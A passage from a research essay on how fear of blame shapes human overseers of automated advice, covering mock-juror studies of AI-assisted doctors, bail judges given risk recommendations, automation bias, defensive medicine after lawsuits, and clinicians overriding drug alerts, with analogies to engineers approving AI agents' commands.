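| US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

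All four groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. The gap was 1.9 points in the first study, but it reflects both rejecting the AI's advice and giving a much larger dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. Doctors with the AI's backing scored 1.22 points higher than doctors without it, both for the standard dose (5.77 against 4.55) and for the larger one (5.09 against 3.87). Giving the standard dose raised a doctor's score by only 0.68 points. So in 2020, the AI's backing protected a doctor more than following normal practice did.

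The same calculation for the later American sample gives 0.42 points for the AI's backing and 0.29 for the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues fairly call the overall pattern a replication, but the effect of the AI's backing shrank by about two-thirds. Americans may have become less impressed by AI. The later study also worded its question differently, asking participants to imagine they were jurors in a lawsuit and consider what "other reasonably careful medical practitioners" could have done.

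When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the first study found a small advantage for doctors who accepted it, and the later study found no reliable difference between accepting and rejecting it in any group. Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2022), in *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability*, note that an influential legal analysis had expected doctors to be liable when they followed unorthodox AI advice that proved wrong, but the mock jurors were inclined not to hold them liable.

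In the model's terms, o is larger than a when the AI gives conventional advice, and the two are roughly equal when it gives unconventional advice. Expected blame should therefore make doctors more likely to accept conventional advice, even when they have grounds to think that a particular patient needs something else. This effect may be weak, because fifteen of the sixteen averages are above the midpoint of the scale, which means participants mostly leaned towards excusing the doctor whatever the doctor did. The experiments also start from a patient who has already been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident that the advice is dangerous can avoid both the injury and the lawsuit by rejecting it.

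Studies of how people blame radiologists have found a similar asymmetry with a more common kind of AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist culpable if an AI had detected the abnormality. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that a radiologist who contradicts a correct AI could be worse off than one who misses the same finding without AI. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the radiologist gained little protection, according to a summary by the medical podcast Code & Cure.

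The penalty for disagreeing with an AI depends on what jurors know about it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reported that the penalty was smaller when participants learned the system's error rates. That makes sense, because a radiologist whose software often flags healthy scans has to contradict it regularly.

Whether jurors find fault also depends on how the radiologist reached the decision. In a 2026 follow-up, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Among mock jurors, 75% found fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. A rule requiring two looks might catch more bleeds in practice, or it might mainly give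 radiologists evidence that they were careful. The study can't show which, because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions.

These radiology results cover only missed abnormalities. A radiologist who follows a false alarm sends a healthy patient for more tests, and people are unlikely to sue over that. So we should expect radiologists who rely too much on AI to order too many follow-up scans, as a cautious doctor without AI might also do.

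### Bail judges and the cover that a recommendation provides

Studies of mock jurors show only how onlookers assign blame. The best evidence on whether professionals anticipate that blame and adjust their decisions comes from courts. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied judges in Kentucky who decided over the phone, usually in a few minutes, whether an arrested person had to post money to leave jail. A court officer could tell the judge whether a simple scoring tool rated the person's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high.

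In June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. The scoring tool stayed the same. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, even one as short as "flight risk."

Albright argues that judges face more blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for jailing someone who would have behaved well, because the public can see the first mistake but nobody can prove the second. The recommendation gives a judge who releases someone a partial excuse, because the legislature advised release. In the notation above, it lowers a, the blame for accepting advice that turns out badly, and so raises the threshold for overriding that advice. Judges already had the risk ratings, so the new recommendation should have changed nothing if recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk.

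Judges started following the new advice at once. In the roughly 131,000 cases Albright analysed, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a starting rate of 31%. It did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Albright also compared people just below the cut-off for "high" risk with people just above it. Before the law, those below were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase in the gap is the estimated effect of the recommendation on borderline cases, a rise of about 40% on a base rate of 16%.

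The law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which had been optional, so some judges may have been seeing new information. Albright estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases, and correcting for the rest leaves an increase of 30–40% in borderline cases. Another check looks at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could tell without a rating that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

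This is good evidence that a recommendation affects decisions separately from the information behind it. The evidence that it does so by reducing blame is weaker, because nobody measured what judges feared. They may have followed the advice out of respect for the legislature, or because accepting a default is easier than giving a reason. In a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright is more cautious than in the full paper and concludes that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which would cover effort as well as blame.

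The effect on jail populations may also have been modest. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. This is compatible with Albright's finding, which concerned the first bail decision and not how long people spent in jail. But the variation suggests that a single threshold for all judges hides the difference between those who responded strongly to the advice and those who ignored it.

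Elections provide a more direct test, because the same judge can expect more blame at some times than at others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Soon afterwards, they went back to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra deference doesn't seem to have improved decisions.

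Here the judges feared overriding a "detain" recommendation and releasing someone who went on to commit a crime. The result fits the model, but judges may simply become harsher before elections and so agree with "detain" recommendations more often without deferring to them. Either way, the judges seem to have changed their threshold for detaining defendants without getting better at telling dangerous defendants from safe ones. The Kentucky and election studies both involve simple risk scores and elected officials, who are unusually exposed to public anger. An engineer approving an agent's commands answers mainly to a manager, whose reaction may be easier to predict.

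### Clinicians as liability sinks

A different prediction is that overseers who expect blame will stop using the AI. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. A liability sink absorbs legal responsibility for an AI's recommendations while having little influence over how the AI produces them. The idea is similar to Elish's moral crumple zone but concerns legal responsibility, and the argument for it depends on the details of English law.

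Under guidance from NHS England, a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. An injured patient could try suing the software developer, but would have to identify and prove a defect in an opaque system. The main statute on defective products dates from 1987 and appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The hospital usually pays, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence, but a court must first find that the doctor was at fault. A doctor who then tries to recover money from the developer has the same difficulty proving a defect, and a contract may rule out the claim.

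Lawton and colleagues conclude that many clinicians, worried about consequences they can't control, may "simply turn off the machine". This matches the bottom row of the first table, where both choices are bad for the overseer, who looks for a way to avoid them.

That reasoning is plausible, but Lawton and colleagues predict doctors' behaviour from an analysis of the law and offer no data on how often doctors switch such systems off. Real negligence cases involving medical AI are also scarce, which Tacconelli and colleagues give as their reason for using invented ones. And since the hospital pays any damages, the doctor mostly risks losing reputation and peace of mind, though that could still be enough to change behaviour.

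The mock-jury studies support the prediction in one respect. If jurors judge a radiologist who contradicts a correct AI more harshly than one who never had an AI, a radiologist who expects to disagree with the AI often is safer working without it. But doctors can seldom make that choice alone once their hospital has adopted a system. Refusing to use it may also start to look negligent as more doctors rely on it. Tobia and colleagues expect the legal incentive to accept AI advice to strengthen as its use becomes common, because people base their ideas of what is reasonable on what they think is normal.

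Lawton and colleagues would prefer systems that don't make recommendations. For a patient with diabetes, the software could predict the outcome of each treatment and leave the doctor and patient to discuss the options. Albright's results give this proposal some support. Judges who already had a risk rating changed their decisions when they also received a recommendation, so removing the recommendation might restore some independence. The doctor couldn't then be blamed for overriding a recommendation, or cite one as a defense. It is less clear how this would work for a coding agent, which has to propose a particular command before anyone can approve it.

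### Which kinds of accountability improve judgement

If blame only shifted the threshold for overriding an AI, organisations could use it to trade one kind of mistake for another but would gain little else. The case for holding overseers to account depends on blame also making them put in more effort, which the basic model leaves out. Psychologists have studied how accountability affects effort for decades, mostly in experiments that aren't specific to AI oversight and where participants rarely face more than mild social discomfort.

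The baseline error rate in these experiments is high. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students performed a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students using it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves.

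The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though they had the evidence to override them. The experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always accurate. Overall, the students did better with the aid than without it. Excessive trust in the aid is an unlikely explanation for their errors, because they guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Fear of blame can't explain the errors either, because nobody had threatened them with blame.

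Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether accountability helps, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. This is the most encouraging result for holding overseers accountable, but it is narrow, because the benefit depended on what participants were accountable for, and they could find the correct answer by glancing at the instruments.

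Professionals were less responsive. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability made no significant difference, but pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors. That comparison was not planned in advance, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Still, it suggests that experienced staff may have a settled sense of responsibility long before a manager announces a new rule.

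Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this literature in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they can simply agree with it, and if they have already committed themselves, they tend to spend their effort defending what they did.

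Blame after an incident does not fit these conditions well. The overseer has already acted, so they must first defend what they did. When they make later decisions, they know in advance that they will be held accountable, but they also know what the audience wants. A team that has just watched a manager reprimand a colleague for approving a destructive script knows that nobody will criticise it for refusing the next script that looks similar, so it can satisfy the manager without reading that script.

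Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out. Process accountability has generally produced better decisions in laboratory studies. An overseer judged by outcomes can be blamed for a sound decision that turned out badly and escape blame for a careless one that turned out well. The double-look result with mock jurors suggests that people give some credit for process even when asked about fault after a bad outcome.

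In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts put their energy into looking rigorous. An AI overseer might likewise fill in a form for every decision without understanding the outputs any better. But outcome accountability can encourage people to stay close to the consensus, reasoning that their bosses can't fire everyone. For someone supervising an AI, the closest thing to a consensus is often the system's own recommendation.

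How accountability affects judgement also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability when each cue could be weighed separately, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on the others. Much AI oversight involves cues that depend on each other in this way. For example, a command that deletes every file in a folder is routine in a test environment but disastrous in a live one, so making an engineer justify each item on a checklist may not help them recognise the dangerous combination.

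Tetlock and Mellers also ask whether analysts already get nearly everything they can from the available evidence. If they do, holding them more accountable for outcomes would only change which errors they make. Overseers of AI often have more room to improve, as did the students who ignored accurate instruments. But pressure can't make up for important information that the interface doesn't show, as happened with the gauges at Three Mile Island.

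Recent research has done more to confirm that wrong AI advice misleads people than to test whether accountability helps. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews evidence that doctors read scans much less accurately when an AI's suggestions are wrong, and that wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI. These findings come from small or single studies, none of which was designed to test the effect of blame.

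A study of professional tennis shows what happens when mistakes become more embarrassing, although in this case the machine checks the human. Almog and colleagues (2024) compared umpires' calls before and after tournaments introduced a ball-tracking system that could publicly overrule them. The umpires made fewer mistakes overall, which suggests that they paid closer attention. They also called more balls in, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes were balls that had landed out. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, and the umpires apparently dreaded being corrected on those calls more. Umpires learn the right answer within seconds, in front of a crowd. An engineer who rejects a harmless script may never find out that it was harmless, so the same discomfort has much less chance of improving the engineer's judgement.

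## Defensive practice among clinicians after errors, complaints and lawsuits

Doctors who make a bad decision can face complaints, investigations and lawsuits that last for years. Researchers have surveyed thousands of doctors about how they changed afterwards, and have used medical records to track what some of them did. These studies aren't about supervising AI, but they are relevant because many of the doctors faced real blame, unlike the participants in the laboratory experiments.

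### What doctors report after their own mistakes

Wu, Folkman and colleagues surveyed 254 trainee doctors in three hospital training programmes for *Do house officers learn from their mistakes?* (2003, reprinted from 1991). The questionnaire asked about their most significant mistake of the past year and any changes in practice that followed. Of the 114 who described a mistake, nearly a third said the patient had died, although many of the patients were already very ill and might have died anyway.

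In at least three of the mistakes, the trainee failed to catch somebody else's error, which is an overseer's job. One trainee wrote, "I approved the intern's admission orders without noting a significant error." The orders specified 180 mg of a heart drug instead of 80 mg, and the patient died within two hours of the first dose.

Almost all the trainees (98%) reported at least one constructive change, such as paying more attention to detail or checking clinical data personally. Only 18% reported a defensive change, which meant keeping mistakes to themselves or avoiding similar patients. The questionnaire listed nine constructive changes and only two defensive ones, which makes the contrast less striking. Doctors may also be less willing to admit hiding mistakes than to say they read more.

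All of these trainees had made a mistake, so comparing those who felt judged with those who didn't partly separates the effect of blame from the effect of the error. Trainees who thought their institution had been judgmental reported more defensive change (β = 0.37). Both scales run from 0 to 100, and moving from "disagree somewhat" to "agree somewhat" adds 34 points. A trainee who agreed somewhat that the institution was judgmental would therefore score about 13 points higher for defensive change than one who disagreed somewhat. The average score for defensive change was 18.

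However, trainees who felt judged by their institution did not report less constructive change. They seem to have picked up defensive habits without giving up useful ones. Accepting responsibility for the mistake and discussing it with others predicted more constructive change, while trainees who attributed the mistake to overwork reported less.

The evidence for the link with blame is thin. Each of the two scales has only two questions. The judgment scale had a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of reliability that is 1 when the questions on a scale agree perfectly) of 0.30, which implies a correlation of only about 0.18 between its questions. The alpha for defensive change was also low, at 0.57. Wu and colleagues warn that lopsided answers make these figures hard to interpret.

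The two questions about judgment were apparently whether the administration was judgmental and whether the hospital's atmosphere discouraged talking about mistakes. If so, the result is partly circular, because a trainee who feels unable to talk about mistakes will report keeping them quiet. The scale for accepting responsibility has a similar flaw, since one of its three items was promising to do things differently next time.

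Fewer than half of the trainees completed and returned the questionnaire, and Wu and colleagues suspect that those who didn't felt more defensive. Personality could also explain the pattern, because an anxious trainee might both perceive more judgment and hide more mistakes.

Two later surveys asked similar questions elsewhere. Bari, Khan and Rathore (2016), in *Medical errors; causes, consequences, emotional response and resulting behavioral change*, surveyed 130 trainee paediatricians in Lahore, nearly all of whom described an error. Ben Saida, Grira and colleagues (2022), in *North-African doctors as second victims of medical errors*, analysed answers from 268 doctors at two Tunisian hospitals, all of whom had made an error.

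| Reported change after an error | Wu and colleagues | Bari and colleagues | Ben Saida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay more attention to detail | 82% | 85% | 70% |
| Trust others' judgement less | 49% | 53% | 16% |
| Order more tests | 26% | 31% | Not reported |
| Keep mistakes to themselves | 13% | 23% | 12% |
| Avoid similar patients | 6% | 11% | 7% |

In Lahore, 93% of the trainees said they had become more careful, and 16% said they saw fewer patients. Those who had told nobody about the error were more likely to avoid similar patients and to order more tests. But neither of the later surveys compared doctors who were blamed with doctors who weren't, so the table mainly describes the effect of making an error. Across the surveys, most doctors said they became more careful, and a minority said they began to hide or avoid things.

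All three surveys count trusting other people less as a form of vigilance, and therefore as an improvement. But trusting an AI system less may not improve oversight if the system is usually right.

### Doctors with and without complaints

Bourne, Wynants and colleagues (2015) came closer to studying blame itself in *The impact of complaints procedures on the welfare, health and clinical practise*, because a complaint is an accusation and the doctor may have done nothing wrong. They invited 95,636 members of the British Medical Association to take a survey, and 7,926 completed it. Some of these doctors had received complaints, which ranged from informal ones to referral to the General Medical Council, the regulator that can end a doctor's career.

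The survey measured two kinds of defensive practice. Hedging, or excessive caution, had nine items, including ordering more tests than necessary, seeking unnecessary second opinions and admitting patients who could safely have gone home. Avoidance had three items: giving up parts of the job, refusing high-risk patients and avoiding a particular invasive procedure. The survey counted doctors as hedging or avoiding if they reported doing any of the items in that category, even rarely.

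| Experience of complaints | Doctors | Any hedging | Any avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of their own | 1,780 | 81.7% | 46.1% |
| Resolved more than six months ago | 3,889 | 82.6% | 42.9% |
| Current, or resolved within six months | 2,257 | 88.6% | 49.8% |

Overall, 84% of the doctors reported hedging, but it was also common among doctors who had never had a complaint (first row). Doctors with a recent complaint were only about 7 percentage points more likely to report hedging than those who had never had one, and about 4 points more likely to report avoidance. Doctors with an older complaint hedged about as much as those with none, and avoided slightly less. Moderate or severe depression was nearly twice as common among doctors with a recent complaint as among those with none, so the survey could detect large differences where they existed.

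The doctors in the first row had still seen colleagues go through complaints, and they reported how they had changed as a result. If their answers are accurate, watching someone else go through a complaint has nearly as much effect as going through one. An engineering team might similarly become defensive after a single public reprimand. But doctors may hedge for many reasons, and a question that mentions complaints could lead them to blame complaints for habits they already had. We can't separate these explanations using the survey, because it had no group without exposure to complaints.

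The simple percentages also don't show how much each doctor hedged. Doctors with a recent complaint had 33% higher odds of more severe hedging than doctors with an older one, and 20% higher odds of more severe avoidance. This would be expected if complaints cause defensive practice that later fades. It could also mean that doctors forget, or that the worst affected left the profession and never received the survey.

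The results for avoidance are especially uncertain. About a fifth of the answers on defensive practice were missing, and when Bourne and colleagues assumed that the doctors who skipped these questions were more defensive than the rest, those with older complaints appeared the most avoidant. Only 11.4% of the invited doctors responded.

Doctors may fear criticism from colleagues more than lawsuits or regulators. The 17 doctors interviewed for *A qualitative interview study of Australian physicians on defensive practice* (Ries, Johnston and Jansen, 2022) described such criticism as a stronger influence than the threat of legal action. One said it was easier to talk about lawyers than about "our fear of looking bad in front of each other". Another explained that excessive testing is appealing because it lets a doctor say, after a bad outcome, "it wasn't my fault because I did all the tests".

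These doctors had an interest in medical law or worked at hospitals that campaign against unnecessary care, so they may see more defensive practice than others do. One of Bourne and colleagues' findings is also some evidence against an effect of peer criticism, because the odds of more severe hedging were about a third lower when the complaint came from medical colleagues and generally higher when it came from a patient. Still, if peer criticism is enough to change what doctors do, the findings are more relevant to software engineers, who rarely face lawsuits over a bad approval but often have to explain one to their team.

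### Surgeons under scrutiny

Recent interviews with surgeons give a better sense of how caution and self-protection differ for the people experiencing them. In *The impact of perioperative adverse events on kidney transplant surgeons*, Laverty, Stevenson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 British consultants about an event during or after a transplant that had harmed a patient. Many became more conservative immediately afterwards, then gradually returned to their usual attitude to risk. One took slightly longer to join blood vessels, perhaps because of extra checking. Another decided that the old technique wasn't good enough and went to watch how colleagues did it.

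Scrutiny, by contrast, led one surgeon to consider reversing decisions that still seemed right, because of "the perception of your peers". The same surgeon went ahead with a risky transplant after concluding that refusing the kidney would have helped the department's statistics more than the patient. Refusing it would have been a clear case of defensive practice, but it would have looked prudent to anyone reading the records.

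Several of the surgeons valued departmental meetings to review complications, as long as nobody made the discussion personal. One said a different review, in which aggressive questioning seemed to be "looking for blame", was destructive. But the surgeons worried about what colleagues thought of them more often than they reported hearing criticism, so overseers might still expect blame even in an organisation that avoids blaming people.

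Fifteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. The surgeons also described their own reasons, and few people would admit to an interviewer that they had refused a patient a kidney to protect themselves.

### Prescribing after a patient's bleed

*Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) used medical records from Ontario, so it did not rely on doctors to notice and admit how they had changed, as surveys and interviews do. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can let blood clots form and cause strokes. Warfarin prevents clots but can cause serious bleeding, so a doctor risks harming the patient whether or not they prescribe it.

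Choudhry and colleagues studied 530 doctors who had a patient with a major bleed while on warfarin. They compared the doctors' other patients with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before and the 90 days after the bleed. The odds of prescribing warfarin were 21% lower afterwards. If half of the patients had been getting the drug before, that would mean about 44% after. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to no change. The doctors prescribed ACE inhibitors, which the researchers used as a neutral comparison, as often as before, so they hadn't become reluctant to prescribe in general.

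A stroke in a patient who was not on warfarin had no detectable effect on how often the doctor prescribed it to others. Both events provide a little evidence about the risks, so a doctor who was only updating on that evidence should respond slightly to each. Responding only to the bleed suggests that doctors take harm from a drug they prescribed more seriously than harm from withholding one. They may feel more guilt about it or expect more criticism.

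The study doesn't record whether anyone blamed these doctors, and a bleed doesn't prove an error, since it can happen even with the right treatment. The study therefore shows the effect of a bad outcome, usually without formal blame. The effect was also larger when more time had passed since the bleed, which fits poorly with the surgeons' accounts of a brief loss of nerve.

Since a bad outcome can change a doctor's practice by itself, studies of lawsuits have to separate its effect from that of the accusation.

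### Testing after a malpractice claim

Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021), in *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?*, offer the most detailed evidence on how doctors practice after a malpractice claim. They combined records of malpractice claims in Florida with records of every patient discharged from the state's emergency departments between 2005 and late 2013. About a quarter of the state's roughly 2,700 emergency specialists faced a claim in that time. They compared these doctors with similar doctors who had no claim, from two years before the claim to two years after.

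After a claim, the cost of treating each discharged patient rose by 4.3% relative to the comparison group. Laboratory tests accounted for much of the change. Accused doctors were slightly more likely to order them, and spent 4.2% more on patients who had any. The overall increase falls to 3.2% after adjusting for the dates of the injury, the lawsuit and the settlement. It falls to 2.0% after allowing each doctor a separate trend over time, and is then not statistically significant by the usual standard. Carroll and colleagues think this last adjustment may remove some of the real effect.

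The timing helps separate the effect of blame from the effect of the error. Patients' lawyers filed claims an average of 15 months after the injury. Costs rose after the claim, but changes after the injury were small and statistically insignificant. However, emergency doctors often don't find out what happened to a patient they sent home. In one claim, a doctor diagnosed a migraine in a patient who turned out nine days later to have a brain haemorrhage. That doctor may have learned of the haemorrhage and the accusation at the same time. If so, the increase in testing could reflect shock at the harm as well as fear of the lawsuit.

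Several findings suggest that the doctors weren't correcting a particular mistake. Doctors accused over the care of a pregnant patient spent more on all their patients, not especially on pregnant ones. Doctors responded about as strongly to claims that ended without payment as to claims that ended in large payments. They did not order more chest scans for patients with breathing trouble or chest pain and a history of cancer or lung disease, for whom these scans are most useful. They also did not order more back scans for patients with simple back pain, for whom these scans are rarely useful.

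*Malpractice Allegations Alter Practice Patterns of Emergency Department Doctors* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, interprets the increase in testing across all patients as a response to general pressure. It adds that the study doesn't prove the extra tests were defensive, because nobody measured whether they made patients healthier. The increase across all patients is also weaker evidence of general pressure than it seems, because a doctor who missed a haemorrhage by rushing might sensibly conclude that they rush with everyone and order more tests for all their patients.

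Carroll and colleagues found no sign of the avoidance that nearly half of the British doctors reported. Accused doctors discharged about 9% fewer patients, but the drop was similar for low-risk and high-risk conditions, and they were no more likely than others to stop emergency work. Emergency doctors may have less freedom than surgeons to turn down a difficult case. The Florida data also leave out patients whom the doctor admitted to the same hospital. Admitting someone who could go home is a well-known defensive practice, so the study may have missed much of any defensive response.

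Carlson, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Physician Practice Changes After Being Named in a Malpractice Claim*, found no significant change in admissions. The sued doctors also didn't work at a different speed or provide more intensive care per visit. The study compared 65 emergency doctors named in claims with 140 colleagues in the same departments, across 11 US states. It covered about 1.7 million visits, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

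Patients did rate doctors more highly after they were sued, by about 6.5 percentile ranks, and by 10.5 among doctors accused of missing a diagnosis. In Relias Media's *EPs Named in Med/Mal Lawsuits Receive Higher Patient Experience Scores*, Carlson says that nobody knows what these doctors did differently. They may have listened more carefully or explained more. They may also have been friendlier because they had learned that patients who like their doctor are less likely to sue. That would be defensive practice, though patients would still benefit.

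This null result is weaker evidence against the Florida study than it might appear. Sixty-five doctors may be too few to reveal a change of about 4%. Carlson and colleagues measured the intensity of care in relative value units, which reflect the doctor's own billable work and might barely change if the doctor ordered a few extra blood tests. They also compared sued doctors with their colleagues. If a lawsuit makes the whole department more cautious, as the British survey gives some reason to think, this comparison would hide the effect. Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, didn't require their comparison doctors to work in the same hospital.

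Another null result concerns the threat of lawsuits in general. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* examined three US states that had sharply reduced emergency doctors' legal exposure. If fear of lawsuits had been driving unnecessary care, such care should have decreased after the laws changed. The researchers compared scans, charges and hospital admissions in each state, and eight of the nine comparisons showed no reduction attributable to the new laws.

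Personal accusations could still have an effect, because a change in the law is much less vivid than a letter from a lawyer. Carroll and colleagues note that doctors' sense of legal risk bears little relation to their state's laws. Most doctors don't pay damages themselves, and their insurance premiums don't rise with their own record of claims. For most of them, an accusation means lost time and distress, which an engineer can suffer without any lawsuit. Since doctors' sense of risk tracks the law so loosely, a company also can't expect staff to stop protecting themselves just because it has announced a more lenient policy.

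### When extra caution is an improvement

Wu and colleagues did not count ordering more tests after a mistake as a defensive change, because in most of the cases more testing might have prevented the mistake. Bari and colleagues classified the same change as defensive. Either classification could be right, because the value of extra testing depends on how much the doctor tested before.

Defensive practice is defined by the doctor's motive, so it can help or harm patients, depending on how readily the doctor ordered tests before and how much that changed. Suppose the money, radiation and delay involved in a head scan add up to one unit of harm, and finding a brain haemorrhage brings 200 units of benefit. A scan is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a haemorrhage is above 0.5%. A doctor who used to scan only above 2%, and who scans above 0.5% after a lawsuit, has improved, even if fear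 of another lawsuit is the only reason. If the same fear lowers the doctor's threshold to 0.05%, the least useful scans find one haemorrhage in 2,000 and do ten times as much harm as good.

That makes the 4% rise in Florida hard to judge. If emergency doctors were testing too little, the claims may have done some good. The warfarin study is easier to assess in principle, because suitable patients who don't get the drug have a higher risk of stroke. But the doctors may have been prescribing it to some patients who shouldn't have had it, and the published summary doesn't show which patients went without it.

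Caution is more clearly an improvement when it gives the decision-maker new information. The surgeon who watched colleagues operate and the trainees who checked data themselves were better able to tell a good decision from a bad one, so their sensitivity was higher. An engineer can gain this kind of information by first running an agent's script on a copy of the database. Refusing the script outright only lowers the override threshold. Passing it to a colleague helps if the colleague knows more or has more time.

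People learn nothing from avoiding a task, though avoiding it can be right if they lack the skill. Avoidance also tends to look safe because the people it harms never appear in the records of what went wrong. One transplant surgeon called risk aversion "very bad medicine" because a patient who doesn't get a kidney stays on dialysis, with a high risk of death. The equivalent in AI oversight is an engineer not letting an agent attempt useful work, which is more serious for a security fix than for a website update.

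A company could use Carroll and colleagues' test for whether a change is targeted, because an agent's logs record every request and every refusal. If an engineer who once approved a destructive script now rejects mostly commands that delete data, the engineer has probably learned something about those commands. If the engineer's refusals have risen just as much for requests to rename a file, the motive is more likely self-protection, although the engineer may have decided that the agent is generally unreliable. Running a sample of the refused commands in a test environment would show whether that judgement was correct.

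## How clinicians respond when alerts are wrong

Hospital software interrupts doctors and nurses with warnings, and they dismiss most of them, often rightly. The software logs each warning and response, so researchers can see how professionals treat an unreliable system without asking them. These records mainly show how the system's errors affect those responses. Blame is involved in companies' decisions about which warnings to include, and in the prosecution of RaDonda Vaught, an American nurse, for a fatal mistake.

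### Why most alerts are false

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a list of known dangers, such as an allergy, a harmful combination with another drug, or kidneys too weak for the usual dose. If something matches, an alert appears before the order goes through. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often after giving a reason such as "will monitor". Alerts can be wrong, so overriding a false one is good oversight.

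Most alerts are false even when the software is fairly good, because serious dangers are rare. Suppose that 80 of 10,000 orders would seriously harm the patient, and that the software flags 90% of those orders and 10% of the rest. It would produce 72 true alerts and 992 false ones, so an order that triggers an alert would have only about a 7% chance of being dangerous. Halving the number of false alerts would still leave about seven for every true one.

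In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, 10.5% of 374,133 medication orders triggered an alert. Reviewers judged only 28 of 382 sampled alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, but the share among all alerts was probably higher because the researchers deliberately sampled alerts that doctors often override.

When 7% of alerts are true, following all of them makes sense only if missing a real danger is at least 14 times as harmful as needlessly changing a safe order. That is easily true of a fatal allergic reaction, but not of mild nausea. So a high override rate is not in itself a sign of bad oversight. To judge oversight, we need to know which alerts clinicians override.

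### How often clinicians override alerts, and whether they are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors compared a sample of overrides with guidelines and patients' records to decide whether each was appropriate. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from individual studies.

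| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Clinicians were nearly always right to override allergy alerts, often because the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. How often they were right to override alerts about drug interactions and kidney function varied widely between studies. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, so the variation probably comes from differences between hospitals, alert rules and definitions of "appropriate".

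Doctors override valid alerts as well as false ones. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. If the sample is representative, doctors wrongly overrode more than half of all the kidney alerts. But these made up only about 2% of the 197,288 alerts that the system produced, and doctors may have learned from the rest that alerts are rarely worth reading.

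Five of the studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues examined whether inappropriate alert overrides harmed patients, and all five reported more adverse drug events.

### Whether false alerts wear clinicians down

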